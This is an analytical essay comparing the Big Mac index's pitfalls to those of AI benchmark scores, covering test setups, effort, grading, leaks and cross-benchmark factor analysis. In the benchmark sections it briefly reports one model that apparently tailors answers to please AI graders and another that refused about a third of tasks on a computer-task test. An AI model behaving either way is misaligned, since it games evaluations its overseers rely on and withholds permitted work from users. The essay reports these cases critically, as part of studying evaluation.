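All these figures depend on the basket's local share, which is less certain than the burger's. Crucini and Landry estimate the local share of consumer spending at 0.68, close to the 0.70 assumed here, but elsewhere in the paper they put it between 0.48 and 0.53. With a share of 0.50, the basket in the poorer country would cost 0.65, and the burger would make the country look 3.5 points too cheap instead of 10.5 points too expensive.

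The Chinese price levels given earlier, 63% of America's for burgers and 48% for the whole economy, favor the higher estimate. If the burger's local share is 0.55, the formula gives local costs in China that are very roughly a third of America's and a local share of 0.77 for the basket.

In the formula, *a* is the burger's local share at American prices. The same labor and floor space make up only 27% of the burger's price in the poorer country because they are so cheap there. Parsley and Wei calculated their 55% at the average prices of 34 countries, many with lower wages than America, so the American share may be somewhat higher. If it were 0.60, the burger would cost 0.58 in the poorer country and miss the basket by seven points instead of ten and a half.

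## Checking the burger against the whole basket, and correcting for income

If the error formula is right, burger prices should follow price levels fairly well, and poorer countries' currencies should look undervalued even when they aren't. Economists have checked both predictions.

### How closely burgers follow other prices

Pakko and Pollard (2003) found in *Burgernomics* that the Big Mac index does nearly as well as more comprehensive measures of prices across countries. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because exchange rates often differ from the rates implied by the broader measures too. They use the gaps between exchange rates and the rates implied by burger prices to illustrate why purchasing power parity (PPP) so often seems to fail in practice.

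Within a single country, burger prices can drift away from other prices for years. The St. Louis Fed's *How the Big Mac Index Relates to Overall Consumer Inflation* (2024) sets the American burger price and the consumer price index both to 100 in January 2012. By January 2021 the burger had reached 128 and consumer prices 115. Inflation then rose sharply, and by July 2023 consumer prices had risen another 17% and the burger only 14%. When consumer price inflation peaked at 8.5% in July 2022, burger inflation was 4.5%, so anyone relying on the burger would have missed nearly half of it. The burger followed restaurant prices more closely, but those make up only 5.4% of the consumer price index.

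Comparisons between countries have a different problem. Burgers are usually cheaper abroad than in America. Soo (2015), in *Are hamburgers harmless?*, collected 468 burger prices from 39 economies between 2004 and 2015. Only 118 were higher than the American price, and the average was about 21% lower. Taken at face value, this would mean that most of the world's currencies were undervalued against the dollar for most of that period.

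*The Big Mac Index Two Decades On* (Clements, Lan and Seah, 2010; journal version 2012) also found a substantial bias in the index. With that bias corrected, the index tracked exchange rates reasonably well over the medium and long term. Except over short periods, its forecasts were at least as good as those of a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

One way to remove the bias is to compare each currency's gap with its usual gap. If a currency normally looks 40% undervalued and now looks 50% undervalued, only the extra 10 percentage points count as a signal. Robert Cumby's *Forecasting Exchange Rates and Relative Prices with the Hamburger Standard* used this approach on an early sample of 14 countries. A currency that was 10% undervalued relative to its norm rose by 3.5% on average over the following year.

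The gap can also close through prices, and the studies disagree about whether prices or exchange rates adjust more. Clements and colleagues found that exchange rates respond more than prices do. Soo found that the index predicts changes in relative burger prices better than changes in exchange rates. Even when a gap is likely to shrink, then, the currency may not move.

### A 98% fit with 23% errors

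In August 2026 Lars Christensen, the economist who writes The Market Monetarist, tested the index against a much larger collection of prices. He first plotted the exchange rate implied by burger prices against the market rate for 74 currencies over forty years. If burgers cost the same everywhere, every point would lie on a 45-degree line. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.016, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and explained 98% of the variance, but the median distance from the 45-degree line was 23%.

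The fit is so good mainly because currency units differ so much in value. A dollar buys less than one Swiss franc but many thousands of Vietnamese dong, and burger prices differ in the same way. If Vietnam dropped three zeros from its currency, burgers and dollars would both cost a thousandth as many dong. The gap between the two rates would stay the same, but Vietnam's point would move down the line toward the other countries. If every country chose units so that a dollar bought about one of them, all the gaps would remain, but most of the 98% would disappear.

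Large errors can look small on the chart. In July 2026 a dollar bought about twice as many yen on the market as burger prices implied, but the chart's logarithmic scales cover seven powers of ten, so an error of that size takes up only about 4% of its height. A rough calculation from Christensen's two figures suggests that the line would still explain more than 90% of the variance if burger prices were wrong by a factor of two for every currency, in random directions.

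Christensen points out that a 23% error is invisible on the chart but enormous to anyone managing money. He still takes the slope as evidence that Cassel was right about PPP. The slope is good evidence against gross failures of the theory, but it is little help in judging gaps of 10% or 30%, which are the ones people argue about.

A harder and more informative test compares each currency only with itself over time, which removes the differences in units. Christensen found that in this test a 1% rise in a country's relative burger price went with a 0.97% rise in the number of local units per dollar. But countries with very high inflation, where prices and exchange rates both rose many times over, probably account for much of the result.

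He then looked for whatever might explain the remaining gaps, using 2,036 observations of 54 currencies from 1996 to 2025. With E for the number of local currency units that a dollar buys, the final model was:

100 ln E = 2.58 + 0.989B − 15.68P − 0.437G + 27.89C

B is the burger's local price relative to its American price, and P is productivity, measured as GDP per head at constant PPP prices. The equation uses the logarithms of both. G is governance, measured as a country's percentile rank on a World Bank measure of voice and accountability, and C applies only to four city economies. A negative coefficient means a dollar buys fewer units of the local currency, so more productive countries have stronger currencies than their burger prices imply. In a simpler comparison, burgers were about 16% more expensive in a country twice as productive as another.

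The productivity result holds up fairly well. Christensen tried ten measures, and eight had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, including life expectancy, which contains no prices or exchange rates. The governance result is much weaker because its sign reverses when he compares each currency only with itself. He also started with 22 candidate variables and dropped any whose sign contradicted the theory. He acknowledges that this makes the remaining variables look more significant than they are.

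### How the income-adjusted index works

*The Economist* left one step of its own income adjustment unexplained. O’Brien and Ruiz de Vargas (2015), in *Clarifying the Adjusted Big Mac Index*, reconstructed the method from the July 2015 data:

1. Convert every burger price to dollars and plot it against the country's GDP per head.
2. Fit a straight line. In July 2015 it was: expected price = $2.52 + $0.0348 × GDP per head in thousands of dollars.
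3. Compare each country's actual price with its expected price. The eurozone's GDP per head was $40,028, so its expected price was $3.91. The actual price was $4.05, or 3.6% higher.
4. Divide by the same comparison for America. Its burger cost $4.79 against an expected $4.42, or 8.4% more. Since 1.036 ÷ 1.084 = 0.956, the euro was 4.4% undervalued against the dollar.

The last step was the unexplained one. It is why *The Economist* listed the euro as undervalued even though the eurozone's burger was above the line. A country's distance from the line measures its currency against all the others on average, while the published figure measures it against the dollar alone. The difference matters for the yuan:

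| Currency, July 2015 | Gap from the line | Adjusted gap against the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | +8.4% | 0 |
| Euro | +3.6% | −4.4% |
| Yuan | −1.7% | −9.3% |
| Taiwan dollar | −23.0% | −29.0% |

Most of the yuan's 9.3% undervaluation against the dollar came from the dollar being expensive. Against currencies in general, the yuan was almost exactly at the value predicted by the line.

O'Brien and Ruiz de Vargas also tested whether the adjustment improves forecasts. For 36 currencies in five editions of the index between 2011 and 2013, they assumed that exchange rates would move to close each gap within two years. The average error was 34.2 percentage points with the raw index and 22.5 with the adjusted one, and the adjusted forecast was closer 74% of the time.

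That evidence is weaker than it looks. The dollar strengthened over the period. The raw index showed it as overvalued throughout, while the adjusted index showed it as undervalued until January 2015. The test therefore comes close to checking a single prediction, the direction of the dollar, which the adjusted index got right. It also lacked the comparison with a forecast of no change that Clements and colleagues used.

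The line fits loosely, with income explaining 62% of the variation in burger prices in July 2015. Menzie Chinn, an economist who runs the blog Econbrowser, fitted a similar line to the January 2026 prices. A reader called the chart a "cloud of random dots" and bet that removing three or four of them would reverse the slope. Chinn replied that he had run this regression many times, with different years and with broader price data, and that the upward slope was robust. With enough countries, though, some tests favor a curve that rises and then falls, rather than a straight line.

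Both have a point, because the upward slope can be reliable even though we can learn little from any one country's position. At a given level of productivity, burger prices in Christensen's data vary by 50 log points or more, which means the most expensive burger costs at least about 65% more than the cheapest. An earlier Econbrowser post, *Of Big Macs, PPP, the Penn Effect, and Currency Misalignment*, included a prediction interval, the range in which a country with a given income would normally fall. The interval was so wide that it was unclear whether the yuan was undervalued at all.

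### The dispute over the yuan

Christensen wrote his study in reply to Setser, who had cited China's raw burger gap alongside his own current account estimate of 33%. Christensen argued that the gap reflects China's price level, not a mispriced currency. In his final model, the yuan has been overvalued by an average of 11% since 1996, and the latest reading is essentially what the model predicts. With other productivity measures, the average misvaluation is slightly above or below zero.

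His raw gaps, 31% in July and 33% in January, are smaller than the 37% and 40% that menu prices give, possibly because he mistook the percentages for logarithms and converted them. That mistake would produce exactly his numbers (1 − e^−0.37 = 0.31 and 1 − e^−0.40 = 0.33). If it also affected the model's data, the yuan would have been about 10% undervalued in January instead of on the model's line, but that is still far below 33%.

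The World Bank's full basket gives a similar result. Mark Kruger, writing for Yicai Global, compared price levels with income per head in 167 countries. Income explained close to two-thirds of the variation in price levels, and China's price level, at 48% of America's, was slightly above what its income would predict.

But Kruger measured income in dollars at market exchange rates, which Christensen refuses to do because it puts the exchange rate on both sides of the comparison. If the yuan is too cheap, Chinese prices and incomes both look too low in dollars. The line relating price to income then gives a lower expected price, so the yuan looks less undervalued than it is. The same objection applies to the correlation of 0.68 that Soo found between burger gaps and income.

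Kruger also added government spending and national saving to the comparison. China saves 42.5% of its GDP, about twice what is typical at its income level, and countries that save a lot tend to have lower prices. With these added, China's expected price level fell to 41% of America's, which made the yuan look about 16% overvalued. But Setser and others regard China's high saving and its cheap currency as parts of the same problem, so adjusting for saving may remove what they are complaining about.

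Even the full-basket figures are open to dispute. In *Re-estimating the RMB's Purchasing Power Parity*, Chen, Yu and Guo (2025) suspect that the official figures overstate Chinese prices. Their earlier research suggested that the average Chinese person consumes about half as much as the average American, while the World Bank's data imply a sixth as much. If they are right, China's price level is below 48% of America's, and the yuan could fall below the line.

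| Method | Yuan against its estimated correct value |
|---|---|
| Raw Big Mac index, July 2026 | 37% too low |
| Burger prices, adjusted for productivity and governance (The Market Monetarist) | About right |
| Full basket, adjusted for income (Yicai Global) | Slightly too high |
| Full basket, also adjusted for saving and government spending (Yicai Global) | About 16% too high |
| Current account, reported surplus (IMF method) | 21% too low |
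| Current account, Setser's estimate of the surplus | 33% too low |

Setser argues that the yuan is undervalued without relying on burger prices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Should Not Ignore China's Undervalued Currency*, he describes how China's central bank sets a daily midpoint for trading and state banks keep the yuan within a band around it. Recently those banks have been buying about $50 billion of foreign currency a month to stop the yuan from rising further.

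He also uses the productivity argument against the view that the yuan is fairly priced. Chinese factories have been catching up with those in richer countries, which should make the yuan rise. Instead it fell by 10–15% against the dollar in 2022 and 2023. Adjusted for inflation, it is about 10% weaker against the currencies of China's trading partners than it was ten years ago. Christensen's results are compatible with this, since the yuan averaged 11% above his line and is now on it, so it must have become cheaper relative to the line.

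Another objection applies to every method that compares a country with a fitted line. Brookings' *Quantifying China’s substantial RMB undervaluation* points out that most valuation models treat a misalignment as normal if it lasts long enough. Suppose half the countries at China's income level, including China, keep their currencies 20% too cheap. The line passes through the group's average, which is about 10% too low, so China appears to be only 11% undervalued. Comparing a currency with its own past, as Cumby did, is worse in this respect, because a currency that has always been 20% too cheap shows no gap.

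The current account method avoids this problem but requires a judgment about how large a surplus is normal. Brookings estimated that the yuan was more than 20% undervalued if China's normal surplus is 0.5% of GDP, and more than 10% undervalued if it is 2%.

Frankel (2026), in *Undervaluation of Asian currencies*, takes a position between the two sides. He counts an overall current account imbalance as relevant evidence, along with whether a country's goods are cheap even after adjusting for productivity, as China's were twenty years ago. But he traces today's surplus to China's high saving and sees the exchange rate more as a symptom than a cause. A stronger yuan might reduce the surplus, but it would also push more of that saving into investment, which he thinks an economy with falling prices does not need.

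Setser and Christensen are to some extent answering different questions. Christensen asks whether Chinese prices are normal for a country as productive as China, and they seem to be. Setser asks whether China's trade is roughly balanced at today's exchange rate, and it clearly isn't. Both can be right if China saves an unusual amount. But the burger adds little to Setser's case, since China's income accounts for most or all of the burger's price gap.

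### What a gap from the line can mean

Taiwan's gap is harder to explain than China's, though it gets much less attention. According to The Market Monetarist, a Big Mac now costs 61% less in Taiwan than in America, while the model predicts a difference of 21%. That leaves the Taiwan dollar 47% undervalued, whereas it was roughly fairly valued in the mid-1990s. Taiwanese incomes have risen sharply since then, which should have made burgers more expensive relative to American ones. *The Economist*'s older method already showed a 29% undervaluation in 2015.

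Taiwan's currency may be undervalued. The US Treasury lists Taiwan, like China, among the trading partners whose currency practices deserve close attention. But wages and rents in Taiwanese restaurants may also have risen much less than GDP per head, or McDonald's may price its burgers low there. Christensen suggests that geopolitics could play a part. The model leaves all of these in the same residual, the part of the price it can't explain.

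The error formula shows that unusual local costs can easily make a currency look mispriced. Suppose that local inputs in countries at a certain income level normally cost half as much as in America. With a local share of 0.55, the burger should cost 0.725 of the American price. In one such country, restaurant wages and rents are unusually low, so local inputs cost only 0.4 of the American level. Its burger costs 0.67 of the American price, and its currency appears to be 7.6% undervalued. A country with the same income, normal local costs and a currency that really is 7.6% undervalued would have the same burger price. Adding GDP per head to the index can't distinguish the two cases, but figures for restaurant wages and rents might.

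How long a gap lasts can also help explain its cause. In Christensen's model, Norway's krone was 116% overvalued in 2006 and is now within 2% of the line. Sweden's krona went from 94% overvalued in 2011 to 9% undervalued now. Changes that large probably came more from the currencies than from the cost of running a restaurant. The Swiss franc's overvaluation has fallen much more slowly, from 106% in 1995 to 22% now. This suggests that something lasting makes Switzerland expensive, though demand for the franc as a safe place to keep money may also contribute.

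Most gaps seem to close slowly. Christensen estimates that about 9% of a gap from his model closes each year, so half of it remains after seven or eight years. Soo and Cumby find that half the gap closes in only one to one and a half years, but like Parsley and Wei, they let each country have its own normal gap. Burger prices return fairly quickly to what is usual for a country, but much more slowly to what is usual for its income. Much of the residual therefore probably reflects lasting features of the country, such as local costs, taxes or a long-standing currency policy.

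## Finding what besides the model goes into a benchmark score

Much of the price gap between a Big Mac in Switzerland and one in Indonesia comes from wages and rent. Similarly, a benchmark score depends on the model and on the test setup, effort setting and marking method the tester chooses. The developer may also have prepared the model for that particular test. Some of these factors can move a score by tens of points.

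### One model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The model receives a colored grid and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable without naming the setup, which was presumably adapted too. If so, Astra leads by about two points when both models run in adapted setups and trails by about eleven in the standard one.

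ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's September predecessor, explains the two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the private reasoning the model produces before each move, and it condenses the record of the game when that record gets too long.

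OpenAI had been pressing for these two changes since July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. This is a bit like a chess game in which a new player takes over at every move, with a list of the recent moves and a few notes from the previous player. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

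More computing doesn't explain the higher scores. On the games GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the adapted one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) | 16.5 |

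A benchmark score can't be divided into fixed shares for the setup and the effort setting, because how many points extra effort adds depends on the setup. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard setup but less than one in the adapted setup, where the model was already close to 100%. We therefore can't attribute 30 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 points to the setup in the way we can attribute 55% of a burger's price, which is a sum of costs, to local inputs.

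### Which score is fair

ARC Prize argues for the standard setup because a comparison between companies needs the same conditions for all of them. The Decoder reported that, in the July dispute, the foundation responded to OpenAI by defending a uniform approach without provider-specific settings. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

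OpenAI replies that the standard setup doesn't reflect how people use its models. The company trains them to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they run that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A score from a setup that removes this reasoning may be a poor guide to how well a model performs in Codex.

The same conditions can also lower one model's score more than another's. Gemini 4 Argon loses nearly three times as many points as Fable in the standard setup. Argon may be worse at deciding what to write down, or its developer may just have trained it to rely on something the setup removes.

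There is no obvious point at which to stop adapting a setup. OpenAI's two settings are general features of its products and don't target ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness (the software around a model) that goes much further. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. It scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with the stronger model and kept the better result, which can only raise the total.

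OpenAI's figure is more informative for someone who will use the model in Codex, while ARC Prize's, despite its flaws, is more informative for someone comparing how well different models cope with an unfamiliar interface. Since September the foundation has said it will publish both figures with labels, which seems the right policy.

Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score is much harder to defend. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Astra at 99.9% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, a lead of 70 points. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used the adapted setup. Opus 5 had used the standard one, on which Astra scored 62.7%, a lead of 32 points.

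Even that lead comes from comparing Astra at its best effort setting with Opus 5 at "high", the only setting ARC Prize tried for it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had little time. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, which cuts the lead to about 25 points, though the two companies may mean different things by "high".

### Effort, cost and marking

OpenAI's launch table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so the scores partly reflect luck. GPT-6 Astra's six adapted runs ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, and the 99.9% came from the third-highest setting. The gap between the best score and the average is small here, but it would be larger on a test where scores vary more from run to run.

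More effort usually costs more, but Astra was an exception. Its standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while the run with no reasoning cost $49,791, perhaps because poorly planned moves made the games longer. Readers can see how effort affects a score when a tester publishes the score and cost at every setting. A spending limit can also affect which systems appear in a ranking. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude all twelve of Astra's runs.

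The marking rule can matter as much as the answers. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes on each level with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game slowly loses points. Humans can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A reader who takes 48% to mean failing at half the games would badly underrate a model that played as well as a typical person. Comparing a model's score with what people score under the same rule helps avoid this mistake.

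On some tests, another AI model grades the answers. For example, OpenAI used its older GPT-5.4 to grade Claude's answers to a set of medical questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not an experimental result. If it is right, the model will score too high on AI-graded tests, and having people grade a sample of its answers would show the difference.

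Sometimes the named model didn't produce all the answers. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then took over partway through the task, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. The evaluators sensibly reported results for the tasks that Fable completed alone as well as for the mixture.

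### Why a setup is not like rent

A test setup affects a model's score without being part of the model, much as a restaurant's kitchen affects a meal without being part of the recipe. But a setup can be copied or standardized, unlike floor space or wages. A McDonald's in Zurich can't import floor space from Jakarta, while a law firm in Jakarta can switch on the same two OpenAI settings as a firm in Zurich. A company can also copy a rival's software, or a tester can impose one setup on everyone.

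Useful setups spread quickly. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with an off-the-shelf toolkit for software developers, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This result comes from the toolkit's own makers, who may have used different games from those behind the official score. The winning entries in ARC Prize's 2026 competition are all open source too.

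*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a compressed version of Alibaba's freely available Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. It keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI competition's public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, though the two results may come from different games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

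The setup's contribution to a score is therefore local only until users have the setup, after which it behaves like a tradable input. Someone still has to install it and check the results, and the cost of that work differs between places. A setup that keeps track of puzzle rules may also be useless to a firm that wants contract summaries.

### Argentina's cheap Big Mac

The factors besides the model described so far are side effects of running a test. People can also influence the number on purpose, as somebody in Argentina seems to have done with the price of the Big Mac.

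In January 2011 *The Economist* pointed out that Argentine burger prices had been rising nearly twice as fast as official inflation, which many independent economists thought the government was understating. Later that year, journalists in Buenos Aires noticed that the Big Mac cost much less than similar burgers on the same menu and that McDonald's hardly advertised it. They reported that Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, had pressed the company to keep the price down. Any customer could see the odd pricing, but Moreno's role in it is an allegation.

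Customers in Buenos Aires did pay the low Big Mac price recorded in the index, but that price had stopped being a good guide to other Argentine prices. Training a model towards a benchmark has a similar effect. The model can do the benchmark's tasks, but its score becomes a worse guide to how well it would do other tasks. Leaked questions are worse, because a model that has memorized an answer may be unable to solve even a slightly different version of the same problem.

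### Leaked questions and practice

A direct way to look for leaks is to give the model new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its models' training data, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June–August 2026 |
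|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Leaks may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to compare old and new flaws of equal difficulty. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old flaws but seven times as high on the new ones. The old benchmark therefore hid much of the progress from Sol to Astra, as well as overstating what both models could do with recent flaws.

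Training towards a test is harder to prove, because developers rarely publish their training data. Sometimes there is evidence in a model's output. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an older test from the same foundation, use digits to represent colors. ARC Prize (2025) found that a model's reasoning matched the digits to the right colors, although there was no mention of colors in the instructions. The model had almost certainly seen puzzles of this type in training, though not necessarily the ones in the test.

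Practice can raise a system's score by a surprising amount. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 176 billion in Frieder's model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% on the same benchmark in ARC Prize's own list. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but few people would expect the tiny model, which its makers trained from scratch, to be more useful at work than Beam 1.0.

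Claude Opus 5 is a less clear case. It scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, when the previous best in the standard setup was 7.78%. The Decoder says plausible reasons for the jump are targeted training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success. It also says that Anthropic has not explained the gain and that independent tests suggest narrower gains elsewhere. But a real improvement in learning unfamiliar games could produce the same pattern, because most other tests don't measure that skill.

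Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the term "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which developers prioritize high scores while their models lag in the abilities the benchmarks should measure.

### Why benchmarks attract more pressure

McDonald's gains nothing from a country's place in the Big Mac index, and it loses money if it sells burgers too cheaply. A government that wants a different figure has to persuade a private company to change a public price. The Argentine case is memorable partly because it is unusual.

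An AI developer can influence its own score much more easily. It decides what the model trains on and which results to announce, and a high score can attract customers and investors. Training on puzzles may improve reasoning in general, so a developer can train towards a benchmark without cheating and sincerely believe it is building a better model.

There is also more competition. ARC Prize's results list covers 38 model releases between early June and late November 2026, while *The Economist* updates its Big Mac index twice a year. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in the foundation's 2026 competitions, which awarded nearly $1 million in prizes. With so many attempts, some entries will do well on a public leaderboard partly by chance, even if nobody has seen the questions.

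### What private and fresh questions can fix

Keeping questions private helps with both memorized answers and lucky entries. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says the foundation reports the best scores only on question sets it doesn't publish. Competition entries run offline, so their questions can stay fully private. To test a commercial model, the foundation normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so it uses a separate "semi-private" set.

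GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The gap could exist because the public games got into the model's training data, or because they are easier. A tester can help distinguish these explanations by giving both sets to people, or to a model trained before the public games came out.

Developers can practice on the type of question a benchmark uses even if its actual questions are secret. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Some of the rise must reflect better reasoning by the models, and some probably reflects software built for these puzzles. The Decoder describes one such program, a solver by the company Poetiq. When an observer doubted that it would transfer to real work, Poetiq conceded that the solver was specialized but said that the broader system behind it was for general use.

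Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes or judge whether the questions resemble their own work. Fresh questions don't stay fresh, because the software flaws of summer 2026 will be in the training data of later models. Each new batch may also be harder or easier than the last, so scores from different batches are comparable only if some of the same models take both.

Nor do new questions remove the effects of setup, effort or marking. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% both came from the semi-private games.

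Epoch AI has a benchmark that keeps both its questions and its subject secret. It consists of puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game Epoch doesn't name. Models have improved at these puzzles even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game, so training for the test probably can't explain all the progress in benchmark scores.

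## Checking one benchmark against the others, and correcting for release date

Even a score free of leaks and setup effects describes only the tasks in that benchmark. Economists tested the Big Mac as a proxy by comparing its price with prices in general. Nobody can collect a model's results on every task people might want, so evaluators compare benchmarks with one another. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, a model's score on one helps predict its scores on the rest.

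### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how closely pairs of popular benchmarks agree. A rank correlation compares how two benchmarks order the same models, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same subject category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

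If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is about 80% for benchmarks in the same subject and 75% for those in different subjects, so a shared subject adds surprisingly little. These are rough estimates, since some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common.

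In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the capability each was meant to measure. Model rankings on reasoning or knowledge benchmarks often agreed as well with rankings from other groups as with rankings from their own. This makes a reasoning benchmark more useful as a stand-in for general capability than as a measure of reasoning in particular.

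Tests of the same safety concept, by contrast, often agreed only weakly, so one safety score is a poor guide to another. Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than what their makers intended. When BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, was scored for accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

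### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis is a way to check whether a few unobserved abilities could account for the correlations among many tests. Suppose programming and science scores correlate at 0.72, programming and translation at 0.63, and science and translation at 0.56. A single ability can produce all three if it correlates with programming at 0.9, science at 0.8 and translation at 0.7, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

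Those three numbers are the tests' loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that comes from the ability. That share is 81% for programming but only 49% for translation. The rest is noise or something specific to the test.

With more tests, one ability rarely reproduces every correlation exactly, so analysts can add further factors to account for the rest. The factor that accounts for most of the shared variation is called the general factor. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark could measure a separate, unrelated ability, which is the implicit assumption behind many leaderboards, or one ability could account for everything the benchmarks have in common. Real scores are much closer to the second extreme.

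Several unrelated abilities that improved over the same years would produce a general factor, so finding one doesn't prove that models contain a single mechanism that makes them good at everything.

### Twelve benchmarks and a calendar

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company runs every test itself with the same software, which avoids some of the problems with test setups. Zhu kept 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear several times. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results come from those.

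Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning their tasks resemble paid work. One is GDPval, another tests computer tasks done by typing commands, and the other two require the model to use software tools while dealing with a simulated customer. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that academic tests miss, and fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before collecting the data.

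One factor covered as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. In random data of the same size, the largest factor would rarely cover more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. No other factor was larger than chance would produce. A single extracted factor would hold 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. It held 74.5% of the common variance.

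A curve based on release date alone explains about half the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Some of the agreement between benchmarks could therefore arise simply because newer models tend to be better at everything.

Zhu corrected for this much as *The Economist* corrects burger prices for income. For each benchmark, he fitted a line relating scores to release dates and kept only each model's distance from the line. If models released in a certain month typically score 60%, one that scores 70% gets +10. He then repeated the factor analysis on these distances.

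After correcting for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points just missed the pass mark of 15, and Zhu reports that hypothesis as failed. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date probably explains a fair part of the general factor, but we can't tell how much from these data.

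The date trend reflects real improvement in newer models, so whether to remove it depends on the question. It belongs in a measure of how far AI has come since 2023, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month. That buyer needs to know whether a model that scores higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark also does so on others.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. They do group together if the analysis is required to use three factors. But a test of broad knowledge belongs to that group more strongly than two of the four economic benchmarks do, so "economic" may be the wrong name for what the group has in common.

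### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A more practical test is to hide one benchmark and try to predict its scores from the rest. Zhu did this for each economic benchmark in turn, testing each prediction on configurations he had not used to fit it.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained in the hidden economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
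| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

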